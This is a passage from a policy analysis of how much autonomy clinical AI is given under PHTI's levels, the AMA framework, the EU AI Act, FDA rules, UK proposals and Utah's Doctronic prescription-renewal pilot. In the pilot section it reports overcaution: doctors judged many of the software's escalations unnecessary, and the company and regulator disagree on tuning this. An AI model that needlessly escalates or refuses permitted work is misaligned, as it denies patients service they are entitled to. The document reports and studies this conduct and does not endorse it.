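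The chance to intervene can also vary a lot within one level. Suppose that 1,000 patients send in blood pressure readings every week. Clinicians might review 50 of them if the safety threshold is a systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers) of 180, and 300 if it is 150, but both arrangements are Level 3. If the threshold applies only to high readings, nobody will review a patient whose pressure has dropped so low that she faints.

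PHTI doesn't apply its levels to mental health chatbots. It sorts them by purpose instead: general chatbots that people happen to use for emotional support, wellness chatbots that offer coaching, and clinical-grade chatbots that deliver psychotherapy. It lists more safeguards for chatbots that make stronger clinical claims. For general chatbots, these are a clear disclosure that the chatbot isn't therapy, detection of crisis language, and monitoring for misuse. For psychotherapy chatbots, it adds validation against human therapists, traceable logs of decisions, and regulatory oversight.

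Levels based on clinician approval would not have distinguished these chatbots, because clinicians approve almost none of their messages individually. PHTI's participants thought it impractical for humans to review every message and suggested that other software could monitor the conversations. The prescribing scale counts only oversight by clinicians, so a chatbot with excellent software monitoring would get the same level as one with none.

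### Why keep levels?

Levels still help with decisions that need a cutoff, most clearly decisions about what evidence to require. PHTI suggests that evaluators could assess an assistive tool by reviewing whether its past outputs were clinically appropriate. A tool that starts treatment by itself may need monitoring of real patients as it works, with explicit safety floors (minimum standards). This difference makes sense because a clinician can stop a bad recommendation at Level 2 before it reaches anyone, but at Level 3 the patient may already have taken the tablet. A review of old records also can't reveal that patients misread the software's instructions.

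PHTI states that evidence should scale with clinical risk, but its worked example sets evidence requirements by level of automation. Risk doesn't always rise with automation. An automated defibrillator, for example, is safer in a bystander's hands when it has more autonomy. A better rule would use the automation level to set the minimum evidence and require more when the possible harm is more severe. Warfarin software at Level 2 might then need stronger evidence than a Level 3 tool that adjusts a mild drug.

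The line between Levels 2 and 3 matters for liability because it marks the point where a clinician stops making the final decision. PHTI's participants observed that, for most medical technology, the clinician who controls it has been liable, and that developers may have to accept liability themselves if they want their systems to act alone. Before signing a contract, a hospital can use a system's level to see whether the usual assumption that the clinician is liable still holds, though the level isn't enough to determine who was at fault in a given case.

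Payment is a good reason to grade autonomy, but it may become a weaker one. An insurer that pays for a clinician's time needs to know whether a clinician spent any, and PHTI's participants wanted ways to pay for work that AI does with a clinician or alone. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the main US public insurance programmes, also intends to explore payments that reward better outcomes and lower costs instead of the volume of services, according to ExecutiveGov's *CMS Unveils Clinical Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026). An insurer that pays for controlled blood pressure has much less need to know whether a clinician or an AI adjusted the dose.

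### The AMA's four questions

On 13 October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, released a framework that distinguishes most of these things. It covers agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Vaidya (2026) points out in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* that such a system could do serious harm before a clinician can intervene. Kallur's summary for the National Law Review sets out the AMA's four questions, which a clinic might answer for the retinal screener as follows.

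- **Function: what clinical function does the AI perform?** It checks photographs for diabetic eye disease, in adults with diabetes, in an ordinary clinic without an eye specialist.
- **Evidence and risk: what shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails?** The clinic would want results from patients like its own, taken with a similar camera. A false alarm costs a specialist visit, while a miss may cost some of the patient's sight, so the evidence about misses has to be stronger.
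- **Authority and oversight: what may the AI do, and under what conditions?** It may recommend a referral or a routine return without a doctor. It may not grade blurred photographs, and a specialist re-reads a sample of its all-clears.
- **Accountability: who is responsible for its risks and outcomes?** The AMA would assign this by each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The manufacturer would then answer for the grading and the clinic for the photography and for making referrals promptly. The AMA followed this up at the end of October with a fuller account of how the parties should share responsibility, as Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, reported.

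Capability and severity belong to the second question, while permission and the chance to intervene belong to the third. The AMA wants providers to revisit both questions often, on the principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". If the specialist finds no misses, the clinic might let her re-read fewer all-clears, and if she finds several, a doctor might have to confirm every grade.

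Demonstrating good performance takes more cases than one might expect. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent cases, the highest error rate *p* compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small error rates, *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Suppose the software gives 1,200 patients an all-clear each year, and a specialist re-reads 300 of them and finds no misses. The true miss rate could still be about 1%, or 12 patients a year. Lowering that bound to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 re-readings without a miss, which is ten years of work at 300 a year. Clinics could pool their results if their cameras and patients are similar enough.

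Ten years is also much longer than most software goes without an update, which raises the question of whether a new version keeps the authority granted to the old one. Under an approach that PHTI's participants discussed, it largely would keep that authority. Evaluators would validate a principle, such as safe adjustment of medication, and developers could then update the underlying model without a full resubmission. The AMA counts a change in the technology as a reason authority and oversight may change.

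PHTI's approach is reasonable for dosing rules that stay the same from version to version. It is riskier for a model that learns from data, because a new version can have the same average accuracy but fail on different patients. PHTI also compares graduated autonomy to the training of hospital residents, who gain independence as they show competence. The comparison helps until the model is updated, because an update can replace the whole model at once, while a resident remains the same person. Restarting every new version at the lowest level of autonomy isn't workable either. A clinic could instead run its stored photographs through the new version first, and restore the previous level of autonomy if the number of missed cases doesn't increase.

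Unlike levels, the AMA's questions allow two clinics to answer honestly and reach different arrangements for the same product, which makes the product harder to compare and to regulate. The questions have no pass mark, and the provider decides how far the system may act. A hospital that would save money by cutting back oversight could therefore also be the judge of whether the evidence justifies it. The AMA also has an interest in the matter because it represents doctors. AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), published two months earlier, gave physicians a central part in deciding where human oversight remains essential. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) describes the AMA's framework as voluntary, with no requirements for physicians or developers, though the AMA plans to use the questions to guide its work on liability,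 licensure and regulation.

Abu Dhabi's health regulator is trying a similar approach with more authority to enforce it. Its AI Clinician Framework, which Global Times' *The Department of Health* (2026) reported on 22 October, sets out how an AI system might eventually be authorised to do work that would otherwise need a licensed clinician. The regulator would assess the system's competence at each activity and require stronger evidence for a wider scope. Whatever the scope, a physician would oversee the system, and the system would have to refer patients to a physician when needed, so the framework has no equivalent of PHTI's Level 4. The regulator has left the activities, the evidence for each stage and the pass marks to later standards.

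## How much autonomy do regulators allow a clinical system?

EU, US and UK rules for clinical AI do not include a numbered scale of autonomy. EU law requires manufacturers to design certain systems so that people can oversee them. US federal law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if a professional can check the reasons for its advice. In the UK, an advisory commission has recommended that new systems start under supervision and gain wider permission as evidence builds.

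### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its heaviest duties, including human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that covers most AI medical devices. The current wording of the oversight duty, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether the system is used as intended or misused in foreseeable ways. An example of such misuse would be a doctor treating the absence of a sepsis alert as proof that her patient has no sepsis.

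The Act requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". More autonomy should therefore bring stronger oversight, but the Act doesn't provide a scale of autonomy or a way to work out how much oversight a given level needs. A provider can build the measures into the product, like the suspend button on an insulin pump, or specify them for the deployer to carry out. For instance, the maker of a retinal screener might tell clinics to have a specialist re-read some of the images in which the system found no disease.

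Article 14 then lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, including understanding its capacities and limitations and monitoring it for anomalies. For the sepsis alert, this means knowing that nobody has validated it for maternity wards, and noticing if the alerts stop because laboratory results no longer reach the software.

Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias that the Act names. This is probably the weakest of the five requirements, because people can know about a bias and still have it. The legal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds the awareness requirement difficult to enforce, and argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't properly address design and context as causes of the bias. An inspector can check that a manual warns about automation bias, but can hardly check whether a doctor remembers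 the warning at her fortieth alert. The number of alerts she handles also depends partly on how the hospital staffs the ward, which the provider doesn't control.

The next ability is to interpret the output correctly. A doctor who sees "Sepsis Risk High" needs to know roughly how many flagged patients turn out to have sepsis. If only one in ten did, treating every flag as a diagnosis would mean treating nine of every ten flagged patients for a condition they don't have.

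The last two abilities let an overseer take control. She must be able to decide not to use the system in a given situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. She must also be able to intervene or stop the system, and it must stop in a safe state. A clinic can reverse a mistaken referral by cancelling the appointment, but nobody can reverse a dose of insulin, so a pump has to let its wearer intervene earlier. The pump also could not stay suspended all night, because that would not be a safe state.

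Providers have to supply these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about each product. Article 14 also does not require anyone to approve a medical system's outputs before they take effect, such as having a doctor confirm every result from a retinal screener. It does require confirmation for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

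### The hospital's duties

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, as the guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains. For a medical device, the deployer is usually a hospital or other health care facility, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*.

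These duties are fairly close to the Tübingen ethicists' conditions of competence and voluntariness. A hospital that officially let doctors override the sepsis alert but disciplined them for doing so would presumably fail the requirement of authority. It is less clear how much time counts as enough support. A hospital could train its doctors well and still give them 18 seconds per output.

An amendment in July 2026 softened the Act's broader duty on staff AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support it, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The change should matter more for staff such as the assistant who photographs the patient's eyes than for designated overseers, who must still have the necessary competence under Article 26.

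The Act is less suited to an insulin pump used at home. Its definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for a personal, non-professional activity, so the wearer has no duty to train herself, and often no organisation has a duty to train her. Yet she is the only person who can stop the pump overnight, and her ability to do so depends mostly on the manufacturer's design and instructions.

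### Joining oversight to device law

Besides the EU's AI Act, AI medical devices have to comply with the EU's Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) or the parallel regulation on diagnostic tests. The MDR contains no human oversight requirement, as Hogan Lovells points out. An official 2025 FAQ, MDCG 2025-6, explains how the two sets of rules fit together.

The consultancy OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) summarises the FAQ's test for high-risk status. The AI system must be a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device must need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. This covers every device in the MDR's classes IIa, IIb and III, but excludes most devices in class I, the lowest-risk class, because their manufacturers do the assessment.

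The high-risk test also leaves out devices that hospitals make for their own use under the MDR's in-house exemption. A hospital that built its own sepsis alert under this exemption would not need a notified body, so the alert would not be high-risk. A company selling the same algorithm to another hospital would have to comply with Article 14 if its product needed a notified body. Patients in both hospitals face the same risk of a missed infection, and the in-house alert may have had less outside scrutiny. Other parts of the Act, such as its bans on certain practices, still apply to both.

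Manufacturers can add the AI Act's requirements to the quality system and technical files they already keep under device law, and the notified body assesses everything together. For oversight, this mostly means extending their existing work on usability and training. They have to consider what competence the overseer needs, whether she has authority to override the system, and how to protect her from automation bias. OpenRegulatory warns that a stop button alone doesn't amount to a human-oversight strategy, and advises manufacturers to name who can understand, monitor, ignore, override or stop the output.

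According to the FAQ, a substantial modification under the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, and manufacturers must check whether a change qualifies as one separately from whether it is a significant change under device law. A change does not count as substantial if the manufacturer described it in the original documentation and the notified body assessed it then. A company could therefore get advance agreement to retrain its retinal screener on images from new cameras, for example. It would be much harder to describe in advance a model that does not exist yet.

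### How devices stayed in the Act

Manufacturers have lobbied to comply with one law instead of two, and they nearly succeeded. On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the device regulations that would have largely removed AI devices from the AI Act. According to Hogan Lovells, it was unclear whether the law would still have required human oversight of these devices, since the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) did not.

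The European Parliament pursued a similar idea in a separate bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A laws, but legislators have to write those requirements into each Section B law. According to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026), Parliament's amendments of 26 March 2026 would have moved the Section A laws, including those on medical devices, to Section B.

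Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a deal on 7 May that left medical devices in Section A. MedTech Europe, the industry association, complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI had won an exemption after pressure from Germany while medical devices had not. The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved only machinery to Section B and came into force on 27 July 2026.

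The Omnibus also delayed the high-risk duties. Article 14 will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than the date given in MDCG 2025-6. Devices already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly. A retinal screener sold to private clinics in 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 until such a change. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, and this deadline may cover some public hospitals.

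The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that limit particular duties for particular high-risk products. These acts can limit Article 14 and most of the duties on providers, but only where the product's own law gives equivalent or better protection and overall protection does not fall. Parliament or the Council can block an act by objecting within three months.

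An exemption from Article 14 would be hard to justify while the MDR has no oversight duty of its own. A manufacturer could argue that the MDR's rules on risk and usability already achieve the same result, but they were not written to give an overseer these five abilities. The case for an exemption would be stronger if legislators added an oversight duty to the MDR, which they could still do because the December proposal was for a separate law. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), written after the May deal, predicts that the device revision will become the main forum for settling how the two laws fit together. The Omnibus does not allow delegated acts to limit Article 26, so hospitals would keep their duties even if manufacturers gained an exemption.

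Another amendment narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only assists users or optimises performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This could help the maker of a scanner with a scheduling feature, but not the maker of the sepsis alert, because the alert is itself a medical device.

Manufacturers also lack a harmonised standard. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing standards for the AI Act, including one on human oversight, but the work is late. According to MedDeviceGuide's *EU AI Act Omnibus Amendment 2026*, the first draft to reach public enquiry, when outsiders can comment, was the one on quality management, on 30 October 2025. The oversight standard had therefore not reached that stage by then. The preamble to the Omnibus, adopted in July 2026, lists delayed standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome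 than expected.

The standard matters because Article 14 is general and doesn't set a maximum handover time or the share of errors an overseer should catch. Until the EU cites a standard that covers oversight, a manufacturer must rely on the Act's wording to persuade its notified body that people can oversee the product "effectively". The Omnibus also requires the European Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with both the AI Act and the law covering their product.

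### When US law leaves software alone

US federal law has no equivalent of Article 14 for clinical software in general. Human review matters at an earlier stage, when deciding whether the software is a medical device at all. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, and the FDA explains how it reads the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must meet all four of these criteria:

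1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's data or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that the intention is not for her to rely primarily on them.

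The retinal screener fails the first criterion because it analyses photographs of the eye. The insulin doser also fails it because it processes the signal from a glucose sensor. In addition, it doses the patient directly instead of advising a professional.

The sepsis alert is harder to classify. It clearly analyses medical information and gives its output to clinicians, but it may not meet the first criterion. It reads vital signs and laboratory results from the record rather than processing the raw signal of a heart monitor. However, it recalculates the risk as new results arrive, so it may be analysing a pattern. The training organisation CITI Program warns that analysing patterns, like analysing images or signals, makes software more likely to count as a device.

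The fourth criterion is also hard to apply. The alert summarises the factors that may have raised the risk, so a doctor can check the patient's blood pressure and laboratory results. But she can't repeat a calculation that uses 115 items, and with suspected sepsis she may not have long to try. Under the clearance, the flag must not be the sole basis for her judgement, which is a weaker condition than the statute's, that she not rely on it primarily. A doctor who follows the flag after a quick look at the patient's temperature meets the clearance's condition but may well not meet the statute's.

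The alert would be a device if it failed any one criterion, and Bayesian sought and received clearance for it as a device. If the alert had qualified for the exemption, the company could have sold it without FDA review.

The exemption depends on what the software enables and what its maker intends, so the FDA doesn't have to find out whether doctors actually review the reasons for its recommendations. If two companies sell the same algorithm for choosing an antibiotic, and only one shows the guideline and test results behind each recommendation, that product could be exempt while the other is regulated as a device. This gives companies a good reason to explain their software's advice, but doctors who are too busy to read the explanation may be the only safeguard on a product that no regulator has reviewed. The exemption substitutes human oversight for device regulation, while the EU requires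 both.

The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly, which the FDA will generally treat as a device if it meets the ordinary definition. The exemption therefore extends roughly to the end of Level 2 on PHTI's prescribing scale. Software that recommends a new blood pressure dose to a doctor might be exempt, but software that instructs the patient to change the dose would not be.

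On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts criticism of the 2022 version by, among others, the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, who argued that the FDA had added conditions with no clear basis in the statute. Congress set the four criteria, so the FDA could not change them. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, the FDA changed how it interprets them, gave more examples, and described more software for which it does not intend to enforce device rules.

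Lawyers expect the revision to loosen the rules in practice. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) finds the framework intact but expects the new guidance to allow new kinds of output. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) concludes that companies will be able to sell more products without prior FDA review. The FDA's commissioner presented the change as a way to promote innovation in AI, but Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI. It also calls it unusual for the FDA to make changes of this size without asking for public comment. The FDA could later tighten its interpretation again.

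If software is a medical device, the FDA controls its autonomy through the intended use it clears for each product. Bayesian could not use the clearance for its flag to sell a version that orders antibiotics by itself.

### Learner plates in the UK

The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up an independent commission in September 2025 to advise on rules for AI in healthcare. In December the commissioners discussed AI that might match human professionals in many domains. They agreed that regulation should prepare for such systems now, so that the health service could deploy them quickly and safely (National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, *Summary minutes*, 2025). In February they considered a theoretical "earned autonomy" model (National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, 2026).

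A further discussion paper, on agentic AI, came closest to putting autonomy levels into regulation. It proposed tiers of regulation and risk controls based on an agent's level of autonomy, according to the trade magazine Health Service Journal (*Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*, 2026). The commissioners welcomed the idea but wanted more work on what other factors should count, a sensible reservation given the earlier comparison of warfarin with a milder drug. They also advised that agents should progress as human professionals do, showing what they can do before taking on riskier work.

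The National Commission into the Regulation of AI published its final recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commissioners want the regulator to introduce staged authorisation, which they compare to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A new model would first work under close supervision and tight guardrails, then receive fuller authorisation if it proved safe and effective with real patients. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the first stage could take place with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI.

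Staging a product's authorisation differs from staging its autonomy. A retinal screener might grade photographs without a doctor from its first day, but only in five clinics and with a specialist checking every result. Full authorisation would mean more clinics and fewer checks, while the software did the same job. An agent that first suggested doses and later set them would also gain autonomy. The MHRA could use the stages for either purpose, but it would need different evidence for each. It could learn a lot from the screener's early results about how the screener would perform in other clinics. It would learn less from a record of dose suggestions that doctors corrected about what happens when nobody corrects them.

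The MHRA would also have to decide how long the learner stage lasts. A short trial in a few hospitals could catch common errors but miss a rare, fatal one. The commissioners partly address this by recommending continuous monitoring throughout a device's working life and stronger enforcement powers, including fines for manufacturers.

The National Commission's human factors recommendation is the closest UK counterpart to Article 14. Under it, the MHRA would give manufacturers guidance on considering human factors, or how people work with equipment and with each other, while they develop, design and test AI devices. The designers of a sepsis alert might then test it with nurses on a night shift as well as on old records. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, welcomed the proposal in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). The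 guidance would have less force than the EU's legal duty.

The commissioners recommend that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers state which risk controls each side has promised. HTN reports that this should help keep frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The Department of Health and Social Care would also develop a toolkit to help hospitals judge whether they are ready to use a product safely.

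Under the present rules, many manufacturers of AI devices place them in Class I by their own declaration, so regulators know little about the risks, according to the commissioners. A product that enters the market this way might avoid the learner stage unless the classification rules also change. The commissioners recommend defining medical devices more clearly and giving clinical risk more weight in classification.

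The recommendations of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) have no legal force. When they were published, the official page gave no date for the promised separate cross-government response. The government and the MHRA could still accept staged authorisation in principle but leave out the monitoring that would make it safe.

### Is there a ceiling?

None of the three approaches would outright forbid a sepsis alert that orders the first dose of antibiotics unless a nurse cancels the order within ten minutes.

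Under Article 14, the notified body would ask whether the company had strengthened oversight to match the greater autonomy. A cancel button would let the nurse override the order, but ten minutes may be too short if she is looking after twelve patients. In the US, the decision-support exemption could not apply because the software would no longer just advise a professional. The company would need the FDA to agree that the product was safe and effective for its new use. Under the UK proposals, the software might begin in a few well-prepared hospitals, with a doctor checking each order, and the MHRA would permit wider use if the results were good.

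Article 14 comes closest to a general limit, because it sets a minimum of human control. It is hard to apply when nobody could intervene in time, as with Cobbaert's eye-surgery robot. If overseers must be able to stop each action, the robot cannot comply, however good its results are. But the Act requires oversight of systems "during the period in which they are in use", which could mean the months or years for which a hospital uses the robot. On that reading, a team that reviewed every operation and could withdraw the robot might be enough. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" support this more permissive reading, while the requirement for a stop button or similar control supports the stricter one. Because the duty does not apply to devices until 2028, regulators have rarely had to choose between the two.

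In 2025, Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or engaging in therapeutic communication with clients. Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative work, but they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts before using it. Companies cannot offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Utah has allowed more autonomy, with a pilot of automatic prescription renewals.

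The Illinois rule is easier to apply than Article 14 because nobody has to decide how much oversight is proportionate. But it doesn't depend on evidence, so a chatbot that outperformed human therapists in good trials would remain illegal until the legislature changed the law. The rule's reach also depends heavily on what counts as therapy. Someone who tells a general-purpose chatbot about her depression every night may be getting something very like therapy, even if the chatbot's maker has never offered it as therapy.

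## What has happened where clinical systems act without a clinician?

In January 2026 Utah launched a pilot in which software from Doctronic, a telehealth company, renews prescriptions. The state's agreement with the company would eventually let the software send a renewal to a pharmacy before any doctor has seen it. Doctors approved every renewal at first and were still doing so in August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, although PHTI described the pilot as working without human involvement. It isn't clear whether any drugs have moved past that stage since. The results so far therefore reflect software and doctors working together.

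### What Doctronic's software may do

The public contract, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), allows the software only to renew existing prescriptions from a licensed clinician, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The contract also limits how many times a patient can renew a drug before seeing a clinician, in person or by video.

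Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that the list of permitted drugs has about 190 entries and leaves out injectables and ADHD medication. The list includes tablets for blood pressure, cholesterol and depression, as well as contraceptives, painkillers, asthma inhalers, eye drops and vitamins. Some of the drugs are riskier, such as apixaban and rivaroxaban, blood thinners that can cause serious bleeding. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache tablets.

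A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software matches the name and checks Surescripts, a national prescription database, for a more recent dose. She then answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it is working, and any side effects, new illnesses, other medicines, allergies or overdue blood tests. If her answers fit the guidelines, the software approves the renewal. The company charges $4.

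The software must pass a case to a doctor if the case is complex or the information conflicts, and the patient can ask for one at any point. The pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI, can also send it to one of Doctronic's physicians. The doctor who first prescribed the drug has no such role, because Doctronic doesn't alert her to the renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the company leaves that to patients, although the renewal appears in Surescripts.

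The contract reduces human review in three phases. In the first, a doctor checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the software sends renewals itself and doctors review all of them afterwards. In the third, doctors review 5–10% each month. Fierce Healthcare instead reports that the company checks only 10% of cases in the second phase. The difference matters because that is the first phase in which a patient could take a drug whose renewal no doctor had approved.

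Under the original contract, the software could reach the second phase after 250 patients. The state has tightened this rule, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of drugs must now reach 250 renewals separately, and the policy office must approve the move to the second phase. The pilot's first term ran to October 2026, and the office says it will decide whether to continue the pilot, which does not renew automatically.

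Doctronic's evidence before the launch came from urgent care rather than prescription renewals. The company compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits and reported that the treatment plans matched in 99.2% of them and the leading diagnosis in 81%. In urgent care, the main problem is working out what is wrong with someone who has just fallen ill. In a renewal, someone has already made the diagnosis, and the danger is a change since then, such as failing kidneys, a pregnancy or a new medicine from another doctor. Agreement with clinicians in urgent care is weak evidence that the software would notice such changes.

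### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The table scales these results to 1,000 requests, but the actual sample was small.

| | Software recommended renewal | Software escalated to a doctor |
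|---|---|---|
| Requests | 720 | 280 |
| Reviewer agreed | 655 (91%) | 193 (69%) |
| Reviewer did not agree | 65 wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | 87 thought the software overcautious |

A second doctor then reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and usually thought the renewal could go ahead. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the 720 recommended renewals. Neither would approve the remaining 22 or so on the information the software had gathered.

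The 97% figure is biased upward. Second doctors saw only the cases that the first doctors had questioned, so their reviews could raise the approval rate but not lower it. If they had also checked the 655 renewals that the first doctors approved, they would presumably have questioned some of those.

A fairer comparison is with how often doctors disagree among themselves. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. On this measure, that is a respectable result for a new system. The policy office now expects companies in its pilots to publish both rates under its *Regulatory Relief Process*.

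### What reviewers' agreement cannot show

Reviewers judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. For example, a patient taking lisinopril for high blood pressure might tell the software that her last blood test was fine when her potassium was dangerously high. The software would recommend renewal, the reviewer would approve it based on the same account, and the case would count as agreement. Reviewers can catch the software's reasoning errors more easily than a patient's wrong answers.

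Access to the patient's health record would help with this. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to make such access a condition of the pilot. The slides for the medical board list better record requirements among the improvements to the pilot.

The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and people who check a system's output tend to agree with it anyway. The state has started an independent evaluation, which could deal with the conflict of interest. To deal with the tendency to agree, some reviewers would have to decide on a renewal before seeing the software's recommendation.

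Rare harms are even harder to detect. If 250 renewals in a group of drugs produced no serious error, the true rate could still be about 1.2%, by the same rule of thumb used for the retinal screener's missed cases. An error that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 78% chance of not appearing in 250 renewals. The drugs within a group also differ, and a cardiovascular group could reach 250 renewals almost entirely with common blood pressure tablets. The software would then gain the same autonomy for a drug it had rarely renewed.

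Agreement between the software and doctors is also judged at the time of renewal, while the harm from a bad renewal may come weeks later. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic classed the disagreements between its software and its doctors as carrying no more than "minor-to-moderate" risk. This is reassuring about the pilot as it then ran, but a doctor had authorised every renewal and could have stopped a dangerous one. The state also might not have heard about a bleed caused by a renewed drug if the patient's doctor attributed it to something else.

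The same page mentions that outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities. The policy office thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and says that hard stops prevent the software from dispensing controlled substances. Data on ordinary patients would not measure the risk of deliberate misuse, which is separate from the risk of honest error.

Doctronic may also change the software to approve more renewals. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" this way because its doctors thought many escalations were overcautious. The policy office, however, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. That caution is sensible, since the agreement rate of a version that escalated less would have to be measured separately, and the extra renewals would come from cases that the present version escalates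 as doubtful.

### The medical board, the state and the FDA

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it went live. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision that involves reassessing the patient, adjusting the dose and checking for side effects and interactions. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

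The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials wrote that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, that several medical professionals had reviewed it before launch, and that a doctor was approving every renewal. The doctor's approval is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later phases, in which the software would renew prescriptions before a doctor had looked at them.

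Relations have improved since, and the policy office and the board now have a joint working group. Nolla Health was the first company to meet the board before the state approved its pilot, and its software began prescribing acne treatments in Utah in October, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). But in July a panel of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, was overseeing Doctronic's pilot, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

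In January the FDA declined to comment and told Politico that the matter was outside its purview, Becker's Hospital Review reported. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). This position seems to conflict with the FDA's own guidance, under which software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for the decision-support exemption. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Utah can waive only its own rules, so the FDA could still decide that the software is a device and needs authorisation.

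Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, thinks the pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis" rather than outright dismissal, since many rural patients struggle to see a doctor. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises her concerns. Nobody had planned an independent evaluation, Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm, and patients who skip the visit also miss the preventive care that comes with it. The state has acted on the first two concerns by beginning an outside evaluation and barring companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

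In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello also warned of scope creep, saying that once people agree to one use of AI, they soon have much more of it than they had planned.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

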